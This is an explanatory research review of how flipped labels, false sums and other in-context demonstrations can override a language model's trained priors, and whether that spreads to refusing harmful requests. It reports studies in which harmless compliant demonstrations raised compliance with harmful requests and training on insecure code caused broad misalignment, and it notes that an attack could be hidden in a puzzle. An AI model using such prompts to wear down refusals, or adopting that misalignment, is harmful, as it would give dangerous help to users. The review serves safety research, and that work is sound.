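# When in-context evidence of altered rules spreads to safety behavior in language models

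## Ordinary rules, altered rules and safety training in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Training determines most of how a model responds to a prompt. It answers that two and two make four, labels a delighted restaurant review "positive", and refuses to help someone build a weapon. A prompt can change some of this behavior. If it shows several delighted reviews labeled "negative", many models will label the next delighted review "negative" too. The question for AI safety is whether such examples change only how the model labels reviews or also make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. This matters because refusals are one of the main barriers to getting dangerous help from a capable model, and people change rules in prompts every day for ordinary reasons.

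### Predictions, priors and demonstrations

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining, the longest stage of training, uses books, web pages, code and forum threads. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next token a higher probability. For a text y₁, y₂, …, training lowers the loss −Σ log p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁), which is larger when the model gave the actual tokens less probability. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well is demanding. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some procedure for long multiplication, and continuing many different chess games requires the rules of chess.

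A prior is a prediction or behavior that a model has from training, before it processes the evidence in the prompt. One example is labeling delighted reviews as positive. On a broad reading, declining requests for weapons is also a prior, and much of the dispute is about whether a model handles the two in the same way.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior that comes from its prompt, with no change to the weights. It is usually done with demonstrations, or shots, each of which is a worked example in the prompt with an input and an answer. Marks and colleagues recount that researchers in 2021 got a purely pretrained model to act as a rudimentary assistant by placing only fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

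With ordinary demonstrations it is hard to tell what the examples contribute, because they point the same way as the prior. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, pulled the two apart by systematically swapping the answers, a set-up known as flipped labels. A miniature prompt of this type, with an unrelated question at the end, could look like this:

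```
Review: The soup was hot and the bread was fresh.   Label: negative
Review: We waited an hour and the fish was cold.    Label: positive
Review: Friendly staff, and the best pie in town.   Label: negative
Review: The room smelled of damp.                   Label: positive
Review: A lovely evening from start to finish.      Label: ____

Question: In which country is the city of Lyon?     Answer: ____
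```

The model follows the altered rule if it writes "negative" in the upper blank and falls back on the prior if it writes "positive". In the lower blank, "France" means that the model has applied the altered rule only to the reviews. "Germany" would be a sign of spread, a change in behavior outside the task whose rule the prompt altered. If a dangerous request replaced the geography question, a helpful answer from a model that normally refuses would also be spread, and a more worrying kind.

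A single answer proves little, since any model sometimes errs. Wei and colleagues scored accuracy against the true labels on 100 test items per dataset, with 16 demonstrations for each class. Guessing on a two-way task gives 50 percent, so accuracy far below that shows that the model is applying the swapped labels. A model that scores 80 percent with correct demonstrations should score 20 percent with swapped ones if it flips every answer. The largest models of the time fell well below 50 percent, but small ones mostly did not. Testing whether the altered rule spreads to an unrelated question requires a control that asks the same question after the same reviews with correct labels. Otherwise a drop in accuracy might only mean that the restaurant reviews distract the model.

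### Where refusals come from

A model that has only been pretrained does not consistently refuse dangerous requests. It continues them with whatever text would plausibly follow, which might be an answer, another question or an argument on a forum. Models learn to refuse in the later stages of training, and few developers publish what goes into those stages. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for every stage of training an open family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

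Olmo 3's pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as math and code, and another 50 or 100 billion to prepare the model for long documents. The next stage was supervised instruction tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token loss as before. The version of Olmo 3 for everyday chat used about 2.15 million prompts, of which about 110,000, or one in twenty, came from three safety collections. When one of these safety prompts asks for something harmful, the model is trained to imitate a refusal. It thus learns to refuse much as it learned everything else, by learning which text is likely to follow a certain kind of text.

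Preference optimization then trains the model to favor the better of two answers to the same prompt. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimization, a common method that needs no separate model to score answers. For many of the pairs, the better answer came from a model with 32 billion weights and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion. About 27,000 of the 260,000 prompts came from the safety collections, twice the share in instruction tuning. The last stage, reinforcement learning on chat, math and code, rewarded answers that passed a check, which can be a fixed rule for math and code.

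On the developers' own safety benchmarks, nearly all of the models' safety performance came from instruction tuning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 92.1 after that stage, 88.9 after preference optimization and 89.5 at the end of training; the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.5, 89.9 and 87.6. I would not take these small changes as proof that the later stages leave refusals unchanged, because the benchmarks do not test how much a prompt full of examples can change refusals.

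Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, ran that kind of test on the 32-billion-parameter model. They filled prompts with harmful and harmless requests, all answered helpfully. When the model had only been instruction-tuned, adding harmless demonstrations made it more likely to comply with a harmful request at the end of the prompt. They could no longer detect this effect after preference optimization. Two versions of a model with similar safety scores can therefore differ in how much the prompt changes their behavior, at least in this model family.

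Companies differ in what they train a model to do at the boundary. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's older approach as a learned line between full compliance and outright refusal, and calls it brittle when the user's intent is unclear. The newer approach aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits, and was introduced with GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*.

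The written policy behind such training is fairly clear about altered rules. OpenAI (2025) states in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, that a model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safe completion. When instructions conflict, a framework that OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command determines which ones apply. Under this policy, a user may redefine "positive" at will, but the exception for weapons still applies. However, the policy governs a model only as far as training has instilled it, and a model trained on examples may learn something other than the policy from them.

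### Three hypotheses about what the model learns

A model could learn more than one lesson from the four swapped labels in the sample prompt. Under the task-only hypothesis, they change only how the model maps reviews to labels. The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, should then be the same after reviews with swapped labels as after correctly labeled ones. This should hold regardless of how many demonstrations the prompt contains or how faithfully the model follows them.

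The general-discount hypothesis holds that the prompt counts as evidence against training in general. Because one familiar rule has failed, the model gives less weight to everything it learned in training for the rest of the context. Refusals also come from training, so they should weaken, and the model should start to make mistakes about facts such as which country Lyon is in. The effect should grow with the number of demonstrations and, more tellingly, with their variety. A mix of flipped labels, false sums and reversed geography should have a larger effect than the same number of demonstrations with flipped labels alone.

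This picture needs something like a single dial for trust in training, and there is some reason to doubt that one exists. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*

A 2026 paper finds that the best predictor of whether a model follows a document over its training depends on the set-up. When the model can use both the document and its training knowledge, the best predictor is how strongly and how often it encountered the fact in training. When the task specifies which source to use, the type of task predicts best.

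Under the character hypothesis, the model infers what sort of speaker would give such answers and continues as that speaker. The idea goes back to work on truthfulness. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue that web text comes from many sources, that sources reliable on one topic tend to be reliable on others, and that a model predicts such text better if it tracks which kind of source it is reading. They built a toy version in arithmetic, where each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol applied to 3 and 2 gave 5 under one and 1 under the other. Some artificial agents used the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time and others at most 20 percent. A small network trained on their equations could extend an agent's truthfulness to operators it had never seen that agent use, but only if the truthful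 agents formed a recognizable group. This shows spread from some false sums to others, but the setup included nothing like a refusal.

Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to chat assistants. In their account, later training refines one character, the Assistant, and each answer the model trains on is evidence about that character. The prediction for refusals depends on what the character is like. A careless clerk would mislabel reviews and misplace Lyon but still refuse to help with a weapon, whereas a malicious clerk might help. Someone playing a game of opposites would go back to normal when the game ended. If a model gave wrong geography answers but still refused harmful requests, that would count against the task-only hypothesis and be hard to reconcile with a general discount, but it would fit the careless clerk fairly well.

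This flexibility is also a weakness, because the hypothesis can fit almost any result unless the experimenter specifies the character beforehand. Its firmest prediction is that flipped labels should spread to safety behavior less when the prompt announces them as an exercise than when it gives no explanation. This prediction is made by analogy with experiments, cited by Marks and colleagues, in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave broadly, but the same training with prompts that explicitly asked for insecure code did not.

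*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account for models whose weights have changed. Models trained on harmful or insecure material misbehaved less on test prompts that were further from that material in the original model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 settings. Prompts that told a model to play an evil persona did not produce this pattern. The experiments did not test whether distance also matters for demonstrations, but if it does, restaurant reviews should have very little effect on how a model responds to a request about weapons.

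### Compliance, misalignment and confusion

Evidence for spread comes in three forms that are easy to confuse. One is compliance with harmful requests. Dai and Patel gave each model 1,404 harmful requests twice, with different demonstrations each time, and used a classifier to judge whether each reply was a refusal. The compliance rate is one minus the share of refusals, so any reply that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, even if it doesn't help with the request. For example, a model that has just read a page of labels might answer a weapons request with only the word "positive", which would count as compliance.

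A model can also give misaligned answers to harmless questions, for example by praising cruelty when asked for a wish. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, measure this with 64 questions and a second model that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts toward the broad misalignment rate if it scores at least 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the coherence threshold excludes gibberish and refusals that might score low on alignment.

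Some of the usual questions concern quick money or medical safety. A model that has learned reckless financial advice will answer a question about quick money recklessly even if the recklessness hasn't spread beyond finance. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore counts only answers outside the domain of the training data. Liu and colleagues repeat their analysis on 35 questions that avoid the domains in their examples.

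A model may also be confused, which is different from learning the wrong lesson. For each test item, *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records the true answer and the answer that a false rule in the prompt implies, and classifies any other response as "other". Across six leading models from 2026, between 5 and 10 percent of answers were "other", which suggests confusion. In the sample prompt, an example would be giving "negative" as the country of Lyon. "Germany" is harder to classify. It is coherent and false but not hostile, so it would probably not raise a broad misalignment rate, yet it might be real spread. Only the control with correct labels can distinguish it from an ordinary mistake.

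### Prompts that change rules for good reasons

Many prompts alter familiar rules with no ill intent. A novelist sets a story in a world where iron floats, a logician introduces new notation, and a company codes its happiest customers as 1 and its angriest as 5. Researchers do it on purpose to see whether a model can reason beyond what it has memorized. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*

 

A 2026 paper uses 472 math problems in versions that openly change a rule of arithmetic, such as by putting addition before multiplication. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a chess-like game in which the model has to work out the new way of moving assigned to each of eight kinds of piece.

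A model should follow the altered rule in all these cases. If the general-discount hypothesis were true, the novelist and the chess player would be weakening the model's safety behavior without knowing it, and anyone who knew about the effect could hide an attack in a harmless-looking puzzle. Making the model ignore altered rules would be a blunt remedy, because it could then no longer help with the novel or the game.

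A model needs to recognize where a rule applies, and the wording around the examples may be the only clue. The test items in *When Context Misleads* also teach a consistent new rule through demonstrations, but Li and colleagues count following it as an error because phrases in the prompt mark the rule as someone's personal theory or an unsupported revision. A model that applies every demonstrated rule would do well on the rewritten arithmetic but fail on these pseudoscience items.

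## How far models follow flipped labels and false sums

An altered rule can spread to other behavior only if the model has adopted it. If a model still labels delighted reviews "positive" after 32 examples with swapped labels, and then refuses a dangerous request as usual, the refusal is little evidence of whether the rule spreads, because the model never adopted it. In 2023 the evidence suggested that only large models adopt such rules. Later results are more mixed, partly because "scale" can mean the number of parameters, the number of demonstrations or the amount of post-training (all training after pretraining), and increasing these does not always affect adoption in the same direction.

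### Flipped labels in 2023

Wei and colleagues used seven classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and whether two questions mean the same thing. They left one task out of the flipping experiment because it had six classes, and a swap needs two labels. They tested three model families from OpenAI (GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex) and two from Google (PaLM and Flan-PaLM), raising the share of swapped labels in steps from 0 to 100 percent. With half the labels swapped, the labels in the demonstrations are random, so a model that relies on them should drop to guessing. The demonstrations contain a reversed rule only when more than half the labels are swapped.

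The largest InstructGPT model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3 percent accuracy with correct labels to 22.5 percent with every label swapped. It would have scored 9.7 percent if it had reversed all its answers, so it followed the new rule on most but not all items. The lowest score for a PaLM model was 31 percent. Small models' accuracy hardly changed and often stayed above 50 percent even when every demonstration was wrong.

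GPT-3 was in between. When all labels were swapped, the accuracy of even its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance. The demonstrations disrupted its usual labeling but did not replace it with the opposite rule. On two of the tasks, however, this model's accuracy was already about chance with correct labels, so it had little ability to reverse.

Small models might fail to follow flipped labels because they cannot learn any new labeling from examples, or because the usual meanings of the label words override the examples. To test which, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". Models almost always did better with these than with flipped labels, and the gap was widest for medium-sized models. On movie reviews, the mid-sized text-curie-001 was 74 percentage points better at learning the meaningless labels than at following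 the flipped ones. It could evidently learn a new labeling from examples, so the obstacle was the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative".

One exception was the task of sorting sentences into subjective and objective ones, where accuracy dropped in every model family and at every size, including the smallest. Wei and colleagues could not explain this. A plausible guess is that the models have a weaker prior for this task, since the web has many reviews with ratings but few sentences labeled as subjective. The result means that a small model can follow some flipped labels, and that the choice of rule matters as well as the choice of model.

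The evidence for a link to size is also weaker than the headline result suggests. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so Wei and colleagues had to assume their order. The cleanest comparison is within PaLM, whose versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and procedure. GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 differed in training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the gap between them came from size.

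### Post-training can weaken the ability and restore it

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning on about 1,800 tasks. At every size, it was worse than plain PaLM at following flipped labels. Even when all the labels were swapped, no version's accuracy on the original labels fell below chance. But when the labels were meaningless, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat plain PaLM of the same size by 9.6 percentage points. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improved the models' ability to learn from examples but increased their reliance on the labels' familiar meanings even more.

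This result may not hold for instruction tuning in general. The model that followed flipped labels best, text-davinci-002, belongs to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 to isolate the effect, because they could not tell whether the two shared a base model. The finding is therefore best supported for the Flan recipe, in which the label words always had their ordinary meaning. A model trained this way can often solve the task from the instruction and the label names alone, so the training does little to teach it to check whether the demonstrations agree.

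A follow-up removed that shortcut. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, gave Flan-PaLM a further round of training in which only the demonstrations could reveal the task. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take 22 public classification datasets and drop the instructions that explain each task.
2. For each training prompt, pick between 2 and 10 demonstrations per class and a random layout.
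3. Replace the labels with symbols drawn at random from about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and words.
4. Train the model to give the right symbol for a new item, for 4,000 steps in the smaller models and 1,000 in the largest.

A sentiment prompt might pair positive reviews with one arbitrary number and negative reviews with another, and the next prompt would use different symbols, so the model can't succeed by knowing what "positive" means. Training the 8-billion-parameter version for 4,000 steps takes about an hour on 64 of Google's chips.

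The researchers then tested flipped labels on datasets the models had not seen in either round of tuning. They flipped the labels of the test items too, so in this experiment a high score means the model follows the altered rule. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion model and 34.0 for the 540-billion model. None of the training prompts contained flipped labels, but the models had learned to take a label's meaning from the prompt, and this carried over to labels that already had a meaning.

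Because the instruction-tuned models had started far below chance, their average scores after symbol tuning were still not significantly better than guessing. They did clearly follow the reversed rule on a few datasets, including the one with subjective and objective sentences. On ordinary prompts with instructions and normal labels, symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 63.9 to 57.6 percent, while the larger models improved slightly.

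Post-training can change how readily a model follows altered rules, so two models with the same parameter count can differ greatly in this respect. If a study of spread compares refusals in a small model and a large one, any difference it finds may come from how the models were trained rather than from their size.

### False sums with no rule behind them

An early test on GPT-4 used arithmetic instead of labels. Each prompt listed false single-digit sums, such as 6+3=10 and 1+3=18, followed by an unfinished sum for the model to complete. The number of false sums ranged from 0 to 1,024, with 100 prompts at each count. Wrong completions became more common up to 32 false sums, less common up to 128, and more common again up to 1,024, but never exceeded 38 in 100. When the prompt contained two false sums, eight of the 100 replies began with a comment on the sequence instead of a number.

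The dip in the middle is hard to interpret because, with 100 prompts per count, chance alone can shift a rate near 38 percent by almost ten points in either direction. The results show more clearly that a thousand false sums did not make GPT-4 reliably wrong. This may seem to conflict with the flipped-label results, where 32 demonstrations reversed most of a model's answers.

The flipped-label and false-sum tests measure different things. Flipped labels follow a rule, so a model that has inferred it can predict the next answer exactly. The false sums had no such rule, because the experimenter drew four digits at random, used the first two as the question and gave the sum of the other two as the answer, rejecting any that happened to be right. After "5+6=", a model that had fully learned the pattern could infer only that the answer would not be 11.

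Suppose the model assigns probability w to the text continuing with random false sums. The correct answer then has probability 1 − w, and the wrong answers share w. The most likely wrong answer is usually 10, because nine of the 81 possible pairs of digits add up to it, but its probability is only about 0.12 × w. The correct sum therefore remains the most likely answer until w reaches about 0.89, when 0.12 × w exceeds 1 − w.

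The same score can reflect very different probabilities, depending on how the model chooses its answers. A model that always writes its most likely answer can assign an 80 percent probability to the next sum being false and still give the correct one. If it samples answers in proportion to their probability, its error rate equals the probability it assigns to a false sum, so 38 errors in 100 would mean a probability of about 38 percent.

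A consistent false rule would remove this problem and would be the true arithmetic counterpart of flipped labels. If every sum in the prompt were one too high, a model that followed the pattern would write 12 after "5+6=", and one that did not would write 11.

The random version is still useful because it has no rule to learn, so a wrong answer suggests that the model is imitating an unreliable source. This is closer to the character hypothesis than to rule-learning. A low score with flipped labels doesn't need that explanation, since a model can apply a reversed labeling rule without expecting errors elsewhere. Results from the two tests should not be combined into one average of "how often models follow false examples".

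### Small models and the number of demonstrations

Newer tests of flipped labels on text models have mostly used small open models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight of them, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight classification tasks. The paper reports an "override rate" of zero and concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. When a task has two labels and the prompt swaps them, no answer can match both, so even a model that followed the altered rule perfectly would score zero.

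The accuracy figures in the same paper are more informative and show partial flipping, which is substantial for some models. The table gives accuracy against the true labels after eight demonstrations in total, so a score below 50 percent suggests that the model is following the flipped labels.

| Model | Movie reviews, correct labels | Movie reviews, flipped labels | Hate speech, correct labels | Hate speech, flipped labels |
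|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 84.2 | 66.9 | 73.0 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 55.8 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 90.7 | 81.6 | 69.1 | 57.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.8 | 60.9 | 72.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0 | 52.1 | 78.1 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, pretrained only | 91.9 | 37.4 | 75.2 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 47.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 93.1 | 63.0 | 75.1 | 43.1 |

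Model size explains little of how far flipped labels moved the models' answers. Among the three Gemma models, the one with 4 billion parameters was moved least on both tasks. The two versions of Llama-3.1 8B make a better comparison because they have the same size and pretraining. Flipped labels moved the purely pretrained version further on both tasks, as Wei and colleagues found for PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The gap between the two Llama versions is much larger for hate speech than for movie reviews.

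The number of demonstrations had a strong effect. On movie reviews, the pretrained Llama scored 78.5 percent after one flipped demonstration, 83.4 after two, 66.4 after four and 37.4 after eight. Gemma-3 12B fell from 90.1 percent after one to 63.0 after eight, losing ten points between four and eight. Since Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations, a model that still resists the flipped labels after eight may not have been given enough. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which fits a curve to how behavior changes with the number of demonstrations, also finds that models need substantially more demonstrations to follow flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona.

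Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with up to 32 demonstrations. Three were transformers, the standard design for language models, two were state-space models, which condense earlier text into a running state instead of looking back at every token, and two combined both designs. They replaced each correct label with a fixed wrong one in both the demonstrations and the test items, so the wrong label counted as the right answer. All seven models scored higher with demonstrations than without, and the transformers improved most as the number of demonstrations grew.

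This shows that very small models respond to flipped labels whatever their design, but not that they adopt the reversed rule. A model that labels 80 percent of items correctly without demonstrations scores about 20 percent against swapped labels. If the demonstrations merely confuse it into guessing between the two labels, its score rises to 50 percent, a gain of 30 points, though it has learned no new rule. GPT-3 reached this level of guessing in 2023. The difference between confusion and learning the opposite rule matters for an experiment on spread because the two might lead a model to treat the next question quite differently.

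### Large models and pictures that defy expectation

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on the effect of parameter count, because it covers one family of models that read images as well as text, from 2 to 235 billion parameters. The researchers edited pictures to contradict common knowledge, for instance by giving a peacock three legs or making a stop sign diamond-shaped. Models often answer "two" when asked how many legs the peacock has. The researchers then placed up to 32 other pictures with correct answers before the question. Where possible, these examples included ordinary and altered pictures in balanced numbers, so a model could not succeed by always giving an unusual answer.

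With 16 demonstrations, the Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters improved by 27.2 percentage points on the altered pictures and by 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on the altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered pictures. Demonstrations reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 11.5 points on altered pictures that tested which way an object was facing.

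A control with randomly shuffled answers supports the same conclusion. On simple drawings, 32 such demonstrations lowered the largest model's accuracy from 81.1 to 57.5 percent, while the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, went from 63.7 to 63.4 percent. The smallest model apparently made almost no use of the answers in the prompt, whereas the largest used them even when they were worthless.

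So the link between size and the use of demonstrations has held up in at least one recent family. Unlike flipped labels, though, these demonstrations give the true answer for each picture and teach the model to rely on the picture more than on its prior. A model that learns to count the legs of a strange peacock has overcome a prior without accepting anything false. The result supports the claim that larger models let context override their priors, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will adopt a rule that is plainly wrong.

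Models of similar size also differed widely. On counting, 16 demonstrations raised the accuracy of Gemma-4 31B from 42.0 to 76.4 percent, but that of InternVL3.5 38B only from 30.0 to 30.6 percent. This may be partly because demonstrations can lead a model to rely on its count over a misleading expectation only if it can already count. When Wang, Wu and colleagues asked models to count 8 to 16 plain shapes in a drawing, with no misleading expectation, demonstrations did not reliably help.

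### When the prompt states the new rule

A prompt can also state an altered rule in words, and larger models have often been worse at following such rules. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) collected tasks on which performance falls as models grow. One task redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. The smallest model in every series scored above chance, but in more than half of the series, including PaLM, the largest model scored at or below chance. Large PaLM models were thus poor at following a stated redefinition, even though they followed flipped labels better than smaller ones did.

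*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found a similar problem in programming. Its prompts swap the names of two Python functions, so that `print` measures length and `len` prints. Models kept using the names in the usual way, and some became more confident in the mistake as they grew. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave new values to well-known physical constants and units of measurement. Larger models were less accurate and more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the wording of the prompt made some difference but did not stop models from returning to the values they had memorized.

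The opposite trends can be reconciled if larger models have both stronger priors and a greater ability to learn from the prompt. Thirty-two consistent demonstrations would then be enough to override the prior, while a single sentence about π would not. The good scores of small models on the π task may also overstate their understanding, because the prompt contains the digits 462 and a model that merely tends to repeat what it has just read would choose 4.

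It is unclear how far the 2023 failures apply to current models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave nine tasks from the same collection to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which can all reason at length before answering. Performance mostly stayed flat or improved as the reasoning grew longer. This is encouraging, but the experiment varied reasoning length, not model size, so it does not directly test the earlier trend.

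A stated rule can also be fragile. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to use one word to mean another, testing 870 ordered pairs of words. If "letter" means "mouse", a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray should end with "letter". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59 percent and cut that of the ordinary word from 18 to 2 percent.

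The researchers next inserted an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs between the instruction and the test, and the model again preferred "mouse" as the ending. Without the instruction, a sentence that used "letter" where "mouse" belonged had almost no effect. Because one normal example undid a meaning the prompt had explicitly set for this model, an experimenter who states an altered rule and then asks unrelated questions should check that the rule still holds when the refusal test begins.

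### When demonstrations contradict an instruction

In flipped-label tests, the demonstrations compete with the meaning of words. Demonstrations can also compete with an explicit instruction, which is closer to what happens in a long chat. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) built conversations in which the user first tells the model to answer every question with a fixed reply, such as "USA". The researchers wrote the next 1 to 50 replies themselves and attributed them to the model. These replies were all "EU". A new question then tests whether the model follows the instruction or continues the pattern.

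Across 13 models, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 99 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 1 percent for Qwen3 235B. After three contrary replies, only six models still followed the instruction more than half the time. Llama 3.3 70B still followed it 95 percent of the time after 50 contrary replies.

Model size cannot explain this range. Of the three models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 followed the instruction 99 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 89 percent and Hermes-4 2 percent. Scores on a benchmark of hard science questions did not predict the result for fixed replies either. Camassa and Shiller suggest that Meta's post-training may have put special weight on obeying instructions at the start of a conversation, but they leave the question open. Within a family, larger models may follow the instruction less often. For example, Gemma-3 27B followed it 8 percent of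 the time and the 12-billion-parameter version 26 percent. These differences are much smaller than those between developers.

Reasoning before answering helped both models that the researchers tested with and without it, raising Hermes-4 from 2 to 68 percent. But in some cases Hermes-4 reached the instructed reply in its reasoning and then wrote the one that fit the pattern.

Models also resisted longer when the task called for varied sentences, such as translations, than when it called for one fixed phrase. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller gave three models two further tasks. When the models had to classify each question with a single word, they gave in about as easily as with fixed phrases. When they had to write a few sentences on a set topic regardless of the question, they held out at least as well as in translation. Varied output seems to protect a model more than engaging with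 the question does.

Flipped-label results may not carry over to refusals. A label is a single word that appears in the same place in every example, and demonstrations change a model's answers most easily in that format. A refusal or a helpful answer usually runs to several sentences and varies with the request. A model that follows flipped labels after eight examples may need many more before its longer answers change, if they change at all.

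Obedience also depended on what the instruction told the model to say. When the instruction was to say "I love being helpful" and the earlier replies said the opposite, models obeyed 32 percent of the time on average. When the two phrases were swapped, they obeyed 18 percent of the time. In the same test with sentences about the earth's shape, they obeyed 33 percent of the time when told to say it is round and 23 percent when told to say it is flat. Across both pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87 percent of the time when it matched the model's training and 6 percent when it did not. The gap was one percentage point for Llama 3.3 and zero for Gemma-3 27B.

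In Claude Opus 4.6, demonstrations that went against both the instruction and the model's training had little effect, while demonstrations that agreed with its training overrode the instruction almost every time. If refusals behave like these phrases, they would be harder to change in such a model than an arbitrary label. But a fixed phrase about helpfulness is very different from a decision about a dangerous request, and here an explicit instruction also supported the trained behavior. A test would show spread only if flipped labels weakened refusals that the prompt never mentions.

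## How evidence in the context is weighed against prior belief

Whether a model follows an altered rule depends on the strength of its prior and the number of demonstrations in its context. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner would combine the two, and many researchers have proposed that in-context learning approximates it. On this view, an altered rule can affect answers to unrelated questions because a flipped label is evidence about something hidden, such as the type of document or the habits of its writer, and the model's answers should depend on what it has inferred about it.

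### In-context learning as inference about the document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace the ability to pretraining. Most documents are consistent from start to end. A collection of short biographies keeps moving from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model predicts it better once it has worked out what sort of text it is. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that shapes a document its latent concept. A prompt made of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" is an odd sort of biography, but it fits the pattern of names followed by nationalities, and GPT-3's most likely continuation was "Polish". In symbols:

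```
p(answer | prompt)  = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)
p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | concept) × p(concept)
```

The sum runs over all concepts and weights each concept's predicted answer by how probable the concept is given the prompt. A concept is more probable if it was common in training (the prior, p(concept)) and if it makes the text of the prompt likely (the likelihood, p(prompt | concept)).

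Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, an ideal predictor gives the answer that the right concept implies. The proof needs several conditions. The most important for spread is distinguishability, which requires the examples to fit the right concept better than any other, by enough to outweigh the oddness of the prompt's format. If two concepts predict the examples equally well, more examples won't help the predictor choose between them.

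The proof covers text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes where an unseen state determines the next token. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. For real models, the Bayesian account is therefore a hypothesis about behavior that researchers have to test by experiment.

### From Bayes' rule to a learning curve

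Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues turned the idea into a formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They allow only two possibilities: a target concept c, such as "the labels are reversed", and its complement c′, which covers everything else. The prompt x contains N demonstrations that all fit c. The derivation has four steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of c after reading the prompt are the prior odds, p(c)/p(c′), times the likelihood ratio, p(x|c)/p(x|c′). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The first term, the log prior odds, does not depend on the prompt and becomes a constant b. It is negative if training made c improbable.
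2. If every demonstration counted equally, the second term would grow in proportion to N. But earlier studies found that a model's loss on the nth demonstration falls as a power of n, so the formula lets the nth demonstration contribute A/n^α. Here A is the contribution of the first one, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later ones lose force. Added up, N demonstrations contribute about γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α).
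3. Researchers can also change behavior by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They find the vector by averaging the activations for answers that fit c and subtracting the average for answers that do not. If the concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, steering with strength m shifts the log-odds by a·m whatever the prompt contains. The constant a measures how strongly the model responds.
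4. The three terms add up to the log-odds of c, and the function σ converts them into a probability p.

```
log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)
p = σ(log-odds) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))
```

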